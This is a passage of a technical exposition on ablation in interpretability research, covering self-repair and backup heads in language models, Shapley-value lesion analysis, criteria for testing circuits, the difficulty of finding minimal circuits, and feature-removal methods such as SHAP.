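Normalization can offset part of the effect of removing a head. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and an experimenter removes a head that contributes 0.5. If the smaller divisor increases what remains by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although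 no later component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but regard the figure as rough. Zero ablation can change the stream's size especially strongly, so they suggest avoiding it or holding the divisor fixed.

The other mechanism is anti-erasure by small numbers of neurons. For one head in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a single neuron often offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect, but which neuron did this varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, among the tokens with the most self-repair, no neuron was one of the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of them.

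Rushing and Nanda also offer a tentative explanation of why self-repair exists. Each layer may correct whatever error remains in a draft answer carried by the residual stream. A later head that can copy a name would then do so only when an earlier head has not already copied it, as happens when the earlier head is removed. In support, they note that backup name movers do copy names on other kinds of text. However, some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have backups, which counts against the explanation.

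In their view, self-repair does not necessarily prevent researchers from finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and will usually stand out even after partial repair. Components of middling importance are more likely to be misclassified.

### Finding backups by removing the main parts first

A backup that does nothing until the main part fails can be tested for by removing the main part first. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure the size of each candidate's ablation effect with the main parts present and again with them removed, and score the candidate by subtracting the first size from the second.

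If B is a backup or a duplicate, removing it changes the output by 0 while A is present and by 4 once A is gone, so its effect grows by 4. If B is an opposing part, removing it changes the output by 2 while A is present and by 0 once A is gone, so its effect shrinks by 2. An irrelevant part scores 0. The score separates backups from opposing parts, but not from duplicates. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a completely silent backup from a part that does nothing.

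They tested the score on the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. After removing the three name movers, they used it to rank the remaining 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the result depended on which heads they removed.

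The score is high partly because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by looking for heads whose contribution grew after the same removal. Gong and colleagues obtained more independent evidence by removing the name movers and freezing the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads, although the random result varied widely.

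The backup heads already contributed in the intact model, and they contributed more once the name movers were removed. Together they added 0.57 to the logit difference before the removal and 1.68 after it, while the logit difference itself fell from 2.57 to 2.29.

The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. In twelve tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires researchers to already know the main parts.

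### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) differs from Rushing and Nanda in arguing that self-repair has a single explanation. According to the paper, later components respond in fixed proportion to a main component's signal, whether or not anyone ablates that component, and self-repair seems irregular because standard ablations change the signal by different, uncontrolled amounts.

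They asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one detail. The score was the average logit of the correct verdict words minus that of the incorrect ones. In each model, one or two neurons, the *core*, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on this score.

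Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on a statement, *a*′ its activation on the partner, and *m* the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to a value *v* gives a dose of

dose = 2(*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *a*′).

Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4.

| Operation on the true statement | Activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
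| Set to the midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Patch from the false partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 |

In this example, zero ablation removes the signal for "true" and inserts a signal for "false" twice as strong as the one the false statement produces. If another pair of statements gives activations of 5 and 3, zero ablation is a dose of −4. The same intervention therefore delivers different doses to different pairs, which could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed.

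Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later directions contributed to the score at each dose. Most of these directions were single neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or MLP blocks. To measure a contribution, they replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had given the core the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the score fell. They propose the law

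*E*(dose) = own + gain × dose.

*E* is the direction's contribution, *own* is the part that does not depend on the core, and *gain* is its response to the core's signal. They call a direction with a negative gain a *counterweight* and one with a positive gain a *relay*. If we count B's contribution as what it adds to the output, B, the opposing part, has an own value of 0 and a gain of −2. It contributes −2 at a dose of 1 and 0 at a dose of 0. At a dose of −1, A pushes towards the wrong answer and B contributes +2, so B appears to compensate for A, though it follows the same rule at all three doses.

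For one neuron in Gemma, the fitted own value is −0.195 and the gain is −0.653. Its predicted contribution is −0.848 in the intact model, −0.195 at a dose of 0 and +0.458 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who compared only the intact model with the dose of −1 would see the neuron change from harmful to helpful.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, and 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. Directions whose input weights aligned better with the core's output also tended to have gains that were larger in magnitude (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). Before running any ablation, a researcher could therefore use the weights to guess which directions will respond most, but not whether they will help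 or oppose.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, with heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed it, all with negative gains. Head 10.7's gain was by far the largest in magnitude, at −0.886, and the next largest was −0.127. Two of the other three heads had gains too small to distinguish from zero. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they controlled head 10.7 along with the core.

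### How far the dose account reaches

Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task and measured responses at a single answer token. They chose the directions in advance for their links to words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie", so 68 out of 81 is not an estimate for neurons in general. The law also applies only to doses between −1 and 1. At doses below −1, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines. Ordinary ablations often fall outside this range, as replacing head 9.6's output with its average did for 40% of the sentence pairs.

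For the 68 directions, "following the law" means only that the gain was reliably different from zero. The test did not require the response to be a straight line. At the two held-out doses, a curve through the original three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. The curvature was small enough that a line is a fair approximation, but the data are not evidence for a line over other smooth responses. The result for GPT-2 Small is also somewhat fragile. When Ahmad and colleagues left the intact model out of the fit, two of the later heads no longer passed the test, and one head passed even though it comes before the core and so cannot respond to it.

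A component with a negative gain may be a backup rather than one that opposed the answer all along. One neuron in Mistral has an own value of +0.095 and a gain of −0.093. Its predicted contribution is 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 at a dose of 0, when the core's signal is gone. It behaves like a backup, and the line shows that its help increases gradually as the signal is reduced instead of switching on at a threshold. Similarly, five of the seven heads in GPT-2 Small are backup name movers, and Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group already helped the correct name in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out backups that respond only to an ablation.

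The dose account conflicts with Rushing and Nanda's on two points. Rushing and Nanda doubted that there was a single mechanism, while Ahmad and colleagues propose one and attribute the apparent noise to uncontrolled doses. Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on ordinary text, where inputs have no natural partners, so their explanation of the noise is untested. They also find that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%, but the two studies measured different things. Rushing and Nanda replaced a whole head's output, which often shrinks the residual stream, and compared the result with the head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues moved one or two neurons towards another natural value, which need not shrink the stream, and compared the result with the change in later directions' contributions.

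### Separating the responses

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured backups, opposing heads and normalization together. They ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name in indirect object identification and divided the result as follows:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalization.

*Deficit* is what the ablated heads had directly added to the logit difference, and *harm* is how far the logit difference falls. *Release* is how much less the opposing heads suppress the correct name, and *backup* is the net change in what all the other heads and MLP blocks contribute. In the earlier example of an opposing part, the deficit is 4, the release is 2 and the harm is 2.

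In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads caused 0.97 less harm than the deficit. Release accounted for 0.32 of this difference, backup for 0.51, and normalization for most of the rest. The relative contributions of these effects also varied among Pythia models, as the table shows for three sizes at similar deficits.

| Model size | Deficit | Release | Backup | Normalization | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
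| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Opposing heads did most of the compensating in the smallest model, but other components did nearly all of it in the billion-parameter model. This fits Rushing and Nanda's view better than the idea of a single mechanism, although the "backup" column could include components that follow the dose law.

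Another experiment blocked the retrieval heads' output from reaching selected later heads, including the backup heads, but left it in the stream for everything else. The backup heads barely responded, or contributed slightly less, so their usual response must depend on other changes in the network. This counts against the simplest version of the dose law, in which each backup responds directly to the core's output, but it does not refute the law itself, which allows the core's influence to pass through intermediate components.

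In the two smaller models in the table, the logit difference ended up slightly higher than before the ablation. In the largest model, about two thirds of the deficit reached the output. Backups still mattered there, because preventing 34 responding heads from changing their outputs added 0.30 to the harm. But the net response of all the attention heads outside the ablated and opposing groups was only 0.07. Some changes may have cancelled others, though Gupta and colleagues have not tested this. On this task, how well a small model tolerates a removal is a poor guide to how a larger model will respond.

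## Removing several parts together

When some parts of a network duplicate or back up others, removing parts one at a time is a poor guide to what happens when several are removed together. Suppose a network has three parts, A, B and C. Its performance is 1 if A works and at least one of B and C works, and 0 otherwise.

| Parts removed | Performance |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 1 |
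| B and C | 0 |
| A and any others | 0 |

Adding up the effects of single removals can understate the damage from removing several parts together. Removing B or C alone has no effect, but removing both reduces performance from 1 to 0. Adding up effects can also overstate the damage. Removing A lowers performance by 1, as does removing B and C together, but removing all three lowers it by 1, not 2. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, questioned whether single lesions are adequate even for simple nervous systems, and called for experiments that damage several parts at a time.

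### Shapley values

Such experiments produce a result for every combination of parts, but researchers usually want one number per part. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) used the *Shapley value* for this, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

Let *v*(*S*) be the network's performance when only the parts in the set *S* work. Start with every part removed and restore them one at a time in some order, crediting each part with the increase in performance when it returns. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

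*φ*ᵢ = average of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* is the set of parts already restored when *i* returns. Three parts have six orders.

| Order of restoration | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

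A gets the credit whenever B or C has already been restored, which happens in four of the six orders. B gets it only if A has been restored and C has not.

The parts' Shapley values add up to the difference between the intact network's performance and its performance with all the parts removed. A part that never makes a difference gets zero, and two parts that are interchangeable in every combination get the same value. If the performance measure is the sum of two others, a part's value is the sum of its values on those two. The Shapley value is the only rule with all these properties.

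A Shapley value is still an average, so it doesn't show how the parts work together. B's value is 1/6, but removing B lowers performance by 1 if A is working and C is not, and by 0 otherwise. In a second network, A adds 2/3 to performance and B and C each add 1/6, whatever else is working. Its Shapley values are also 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but removing B alone from the full network lowers performance by 1/6 instead of 0, and removing B and C together lowers it by 1/3 instead of 1.

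One remedy is to report the interactions as well. If A, B and C stand for 1 when the part works and 0 when it doesn't, the first network's performance is

AB + AC − ABC.

The last term prevents double counting when B and C both work. Dividing each term equally among the parts in it gives the Shapley values again. A gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The formula contains information that is lost in the averages, but it can have 2ⁿ terms for *n* parts.

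Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used a shortened formula of this kind to study how yeast repairs DNA after exposure to ultraviolet light. They had survival rates for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of five disabled genes, and predicted the rest with a statistical model. One gene, *RAD18*, appeared in every term they kept, so it plays the same role as A. They also computed Shapley values for eight pairs of neurons that worms use to find chemicals. One pair had a negative value, meaning worms did better on average without it. That analysis relied heavily on prediction, because experimenters had tested only 31 of the 256 combinations.

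### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two approaches on a network of 19 neurons that an evolutionary algorithm had designed to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human. Fakhar and Hilgetag removed every neuron and every connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

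Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single removal, but removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections did almost no damage.

Neuron 0 represents the choice to do nothing. An input neuron, labelled −4, excites it, and a connection from neuron 0 to itself inhibits it. If only the self-connection is cut, neuron 0 overrides the neurons for other moves and the player freezes. Cutting the input from neuron −4 as well restores normal play, and removing neuron 0 cuts both connections. Neuroscientists, who first described this in cats, call it a *paradoxical lesion effect*, in which a second lesion reverses the deficit caused by the first.

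Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. Cutting only the connection from neuron −4 changed little, but that connection had a large negative value because it harms networks that lack the self-connection.

Fakhar and Hilgetag's conclusion that single removals give biased results is too strong if the question is about the intact network, which plays about as well without neuron 0. A Shapley value averages a part's effect over many damaged networks, most of which exist only in the experiment. It is more useful for finding parts whose importance depends on other parts, and here it led the researchers to the mechanism.

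They also measured interactions between pairs of connections to find such dependencies directly. They treated a pair as one part and computed its Shapley value, then subtracted the Shapley value of each member with the other removed. In the three-part example, B and C treated as one part share the credit equally with A, so the pair gets 1/2. B also gets 1/2 with C removed, as does C with B removed. The interaction is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2, which is negative because B and C overlap. For A and B, the interaction is 1 − 1/2 − 0 = +1/2, so they are worth more together than separately. Every interaction in the additive network is zero, which distinguishes that network from the first.

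In the game-playing network, the self-connection and the input from neuron −4 had the strongest positive interaction. The interaction estimates are rougher than the Shapley values because the extra computation limited Fakhar and Hilgetag to 100 orders instead of 1,000.

### Estimates for large networks

A network of 19 neurons has 524,288 possible combinations of working neurons, and the number doubles with each additional neuron. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, nevertheless estimated Shapley values for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average, without retraining the network, and used three shortcuts:

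- They sampled random orders instead of trying all of them.
- They gave filters no credit while so much of the network was missing that it barely worked. This made the computation nearly ten times faster.
- They stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100.

The third shortcut gave another speed-up of about ten times. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter, while the faster method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters.

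Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Random filters are a weak comparison, so this result alone does not show that the ranking worked because it accounted for interactions.

The second shortcut, skipping networks that barely work, also affects what the values mean. If it saves nearly nine tenths of the computation, most of a filter's credit must come from networks that keep most of their filters. For a large network, the Shapley value may therefore be closer to the effect of moderate damage than its definition suggests.

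Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, set the fraction of parts to remove at 5% or 10%. They removed a random selection of that size many times, and each time recorded the correct label's logit for a given image minus the highest logit of any wrong label. They then used linear regression to give each part a weight, so that a constant plus the weights of the remaining parts came as close as possible to the recorded values.

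In the three-part example, regression on all eight combinations gives A a weight of 3/4, B and C weights of 1/4 each, and a constant of −1/4. The regression correctly predicts 1 for the intact network. When B and C are both removed, it predicts 1/2, but the true performance is 0, because adding weights cannot represent that either B or C is enough.

How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly the parts interact. Shah and colleagues tested their regression weights on new random removals of 5% of the 22,720 filters in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The predicted and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 when the weights came from single removals. Regression predicted joint removals much better, but it still left more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of that may come from error in estimating the weights, and some must come from interactions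 if there are many parts like B and C.

The weights remained useful for somewhat larger removals. In a smaller classifier, their correlation was 0.74 with 10% of the filters removed, the same share as in the data used to fit them, and 0.68 with 15% removed.

The method needs many runs of the model. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 random removals for the smaller classifier, 100,000 for ResNet-50 and 200,000 for a vision transformer with 82,944 parts. They had to run each image they wanted to explain through every ablated version of the network. The method could still outperform the alternatives with two to five times fewer removals.

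### Tests of a circuit

Researchers who propose a circuit need to show that one particular set of parts carries out the behaviour, which doesn't require a number for every part. They can test for *sufficiency* by removing everything outside the circuit and checking that the behaviour survives, and for *necessity* by removing the circuit and checking that the behaviour fails.

| Proposed circuit | Performance of the circuit alone | Performance without the circuit |
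|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0 |

The circuit of A and B passes both tests, although it leaves out C, which can perform B's function equally well. A circuit that passes both tests may also serve other tasks, as Li and Subramani showed by comparing circuits across tasks.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem with the circuit for indirect object identification, which includes several heads that can replace one another, and they proposed three criteria. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average logit difference when mean ablation removes everything outside a given set.

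- *Faithfulness*: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- *Completeness*: the circuit and the model still perform alike after the same further removals. For every set *K* of parts in the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small.
- *Minimality*: every part of the circuit matters in some situation. For each part *p*, there is a set *K* of other parts in the circuit such that removing *p* after *K* changes *F* substantially.

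The circuit of A and B is faithful but not complete. If *K* is B alone, removing it leaves the circuit with only A and a score of 0, while the network still has A and C and scores 1. The circuit of all three parts is complete, and it is minimal in this sense because B is essential once C is removed.

Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads had an average logit difference within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which they reported as 87% of the model's performance. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's logit, came within 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be better, even though it leaves out heads the model uses.

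The larger circuit did better on completeness than the simpler one when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. They could not test all of the roughly 67 million subsets of the 26 heads, so they searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to *K*. They found sets for which the larger circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. Most of these sets had no obvious interpretation. The simpler circuit did about as badly in this search. The larger circuit therefore fails the completeness criterion in its strict form.

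Every head passed the minimality test, though for some the change was only about 1% of the model's original logit difference. A change that small shows that a head has some influence, but hardly that it is a main part of the mechanism.

### How far a circuit's score can move

The figure of 87% also depends on how the experimenter removes the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices that an experimenter has to make:

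- the size of the parts, such as layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate a part's whole output, one connection between two parts, or an entire path from input to output;
- the replacement value;
- whether to ablate at every token or only at the positions where the circuit does not use that part;
- whether to damage a run on the original sentence or to restore activations in a run on an altered one;
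- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

Some of these choices change the hypothesis being tested. An experimenter can test sufficiency by running the model on the original sentence and ablating everything outside the circuit, so that information about the sentence can flow only through the circuit. The experimenter can instead run the model on an altered sentence and restore the circuit's original activations. Information from the circuit can then travel through other parts of the model, which may help the circuit pass the test.

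Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. This left every connection between two heads in the circuit intact, including ones that their diagram omits. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, keeping the circuit's token positions, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the whole model did.

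A circuit can score above 100% because it leaves out parts that lower the network's score, so a score that high isn't a sign of an especially good circuit. In the earlier example, where B subtracts half of what A supplies, A alone scores 4 and the whole network scores 2, so a circuit without B scores 200%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 348% for one circuit. Adding parts moved the scores slowly and unevenly towards 100%, so a larger circuit was sometimes less faithful than a smaller one.

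Miller and colleagues also found that ablating at every token lowered the score. Using activations from individual sentences instead of averages lowered it too, though the difference was not statistically significant for connections. Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination of choices. Using more sentences to calculate the averages raised the score, and sentences with the subject's name first scored higher than those with it second.

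The score also depends on whether one averages the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. On the real sentences, dividing first also gave substantially higher scores, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Such scores can occur when the model's logit difference is close to zero, so they are weak evidence about the circuit. However, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

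The order of the names also matters for circuits that automated methods find. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences with the correct name first scored −0.12 on sentences in that order and 0.20 on sentences with the subject's name first. A circuit found on sentences with the subject's name first scored −0.25 when the correct name came first and 0.12 when the subject's name came first. Both circuits did better on sentences with the subject's name first, so in this case the name order in the test sentences affected the score more than the order in the sentences used to find the circuit.

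Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim. A circuit described by its connections needs a test that ablates connections, and a circuit that specifies token positions needs a test that distinguishes between those positions. This would remove only some of the variation, because the claim often does not specify which replacement value to use or how to average.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

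*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that different analyses can produce different circuits for the same behaviour in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks and showed that more than one circuit can meet even a single fixed criterion.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They then ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They also interpreted each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

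Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then combines the results. To test whether some neurons represented a step in an algorithm, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. A perfect score on this ablation-style test therefore could not show which algorithm the network used.

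As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

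These counts exaggerate the problem for circuits that have passed stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues tested only for sufficiency, meaning that a circuit gives the right outputs by itself. By that standard, the three-part example has three perfect circuits: A with B, A with C, and all three parts. Only the last meets the completeness criterion, and it is unclear how many of the 85 circuits would meet it. Completeness would not determine which algorithm is correct, because it concerns which parts belong to the circuit and not what they compute.

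Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that does so reliably, but that understanding how the model works requires more. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough, since a completely different explanation may need only one more neuron. Instead, they suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out and testing it by several independent criteria. They tested only toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large language models should explain why.

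### The cost of finding a smallest circuit

Even if researchers agreed to look for the smallest faithful circuit, finding it could be impractical. A network with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ possible circuits, too many to check one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many circuit-finding problems are intractable even for simple multilayer perceptrons, and that accepting an approximate answer often does not help. An efficient method for these problems would also solve others that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution, such as finding a large group of points in a graph that are all connected to one another.

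This worst-case result rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every network, assuming the usual conjectures about computation, but a particular trained network may be much easier. It also doesn't rule out fast methods for weaker goals. Adolfi and colleagues proposed looking for a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is faithful and contains at least one part whose removal would make it unfaithful. An experimenter can put the parts in any order and remove them progressively. The full network is faithful and the empty one is not, so at some point removing one more part must make the circuit unfaithful. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 10 tests for a network of 1,000 parts. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of unnecessary parts.

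Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define stronger versions of minimality. A circuit is *locally minimal* if removing any single part breaks it. In the three-part example, A and B together are locally minimal, but A, B and C together are not, because removing either B or C alone leaves the circuit working. Wang and colleagues' criterion accepts all three parts, so a circuit that one paper calls "minimal" can include backup parts that the other paper's definition would exclude.

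A locally minimal circuit can still contain parts that could be removed together. Suppose a network should output *y* and combines three parts by XOR, one supplying *y* and two supplying *x*. The two copies of *x* cancel, so removing only one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. A circuit is *subset-minimal* if no set of its parts, of any size, can be removed while keeping it faithful. It is *cardinally minimal* if no faithful circuit in the network has fewer parts.

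A simple method removes parts one at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the circuit faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this method produces a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores often lack this property, as the circuits with scores above 100% show, but Hadad and colleagues give stricter tests that have it.

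They look for the smallest circuit by using sets of parts whose removal breaks every circuit. In the three-part example, A alone is one such set, and B and C together are another. A faithful circuit must include at least one part from each set, so the smallest faithful circuits are {A, B} and {A, C}. Finding the smallest collection that includes a part from every set is also hard in the worst case, but existing software often does it quickly.

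Hadad and colleagues also replaced testing on sample inputs with mathematical verification over a continuous range of inputs. In four small image networks, including one that recognizes handwritten digits, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits chosen by testing samples stayed faithful throughout the range, depending on the network. All the verified circuits stayed faithful, and they were only slightly larger. For the digit network, the average circuit grew from 12.6 to 15.8 neurons, but the time to find it rose from 0.3 seconds to about 10 minutes.

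Current verification tools cannot handle state-of-the-art models. Verification also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In the three-part example, the pairs A and B and A and C are equally small and faithful, and neither pair shows that the network has a spare part.

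## Removing input features from a trained model

Feature ablation, like model ablation, requires a replacement value, because most models cannot run with an input missing. A model that predicts house prices from size, age and location needs some number for the age, even when the experimenter wants to know what it would predict without the age.

Most methods for measuring the importance of input features are feature ablations. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 of them, which earlier papers had variously described as deleting information, ignoring features or inserting neutral values. Covert and colleagues trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except in one respect. In their scheme, three choices define each method:

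- how it removes features;
- which behaviour of the model it measures, such as one prediction or the error over a whole data set;
- how it summarizes the results for each feature.

The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues created more than 60 new methods by recombining them. Some of the 26 methods train a new model for each set of features, but the methods below keep the trained model fixed.

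### Occlusion, permutation importance and SHAP

*Occlusion* replaces the pixels in one part of an image at a time, usually with zeros, and measures how much the model's prediction changes. The results form a map of the regions that affect the prediction for that image.

*Permutation importance*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, scores a feature over a whole data set. The experimenter shuffles the feature's column, so that each row gets another row's value, and measures how much the model's error grows. Each value is still realistic, but the column no longer carries information about the outcome or the other columns.

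*SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, explains why one prediction differs from the model's average prediction. It uses the Shapley value from the previous section, with features in place of network parts. Here *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the features in *S* keep their values.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Remove one part at a time |
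| Permutation importance | Values from other rows | Error over a data set | Remove one feature at a time |
| SHAP | Average over possible replacement values | One prediction | Shapley value |

Some methods remove a feature only partly. Covert and colleagues require that the output after a removal not depend on the removed value. Blurring part of a photograph fails this requirement, because large shapes such as mountains survive the blur. LIME is a popular method that removes many random sets of features and fits a simple additive model to the outputs. One version of it, used for tables, also fails the requirement because it replaces a category with a different one. If the feature can only be "yes" or "no", the replacement is always the opposite value, so it carries as much information as the original.

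### Marginal and conditional removal

SHAP draws the missing values from a distribution. *Marginal removal* uses their overall distribution in the data, regardless of the remaining features' values. *Conditional removal* uses their distribution among cases that share those values. If weight is the feature removed for someone two metres tall, marginal removal draws from the weights of people of all heights, while conditional removal draws from the weights of people about two metres tall.

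If *x*ₛ stands for the values of the features kept and *X*ᵣ for the removed features, the two definitions are

marginal: *v*(*S*) = average of *f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ) over all cases;

conditional: *v*(*S*) = average of *f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ) over cases in which *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ.

They agree if the kept and removed features are independent, but can give very different scores if the features are correlated. Suppose the model is *f* = *x*₁, so it ignores *x*₂. Both features have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 1 in the case to be explained.

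| Features kept | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. Without *x*₁, marginal removal uses the overall average of *x*₁, which is 0, while conditional removal uses the average of *x*₁ among cases where *x*₂ is 1, which is 0.9.

Under marginal removal, restoring *x*₁ raises the output by 1 in either order, and restoring *x*₂ never changes it, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0. Under conditional removal, if *x*₁ returns first, it gets 1 and *x*₂ gets 0. If *x*₂ returns first, it gets 0.9 and *x*₁ gets 0.1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.55 for *x*₁ and 0.45 for *x*₂.

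So *x*₂ gets nearly half the credit for a prediction that doesn't use it. All of that credit comes from the order that restores *x*₂ before *x*₁, because *x*₂ is then a good predictor of the missing *x*₁. Removing only *x*₂ from the full set changes nothing under either definition, so a method that removes one feature at a time would give it zero credit.

### The case for marginal removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal removal on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into a program. Height and weight may be related in the world, but an experimenter can enter a different height without changing the weight. The entered numbers cause the program's output, so an experimenter needs no other causal knowledge to study their effects.

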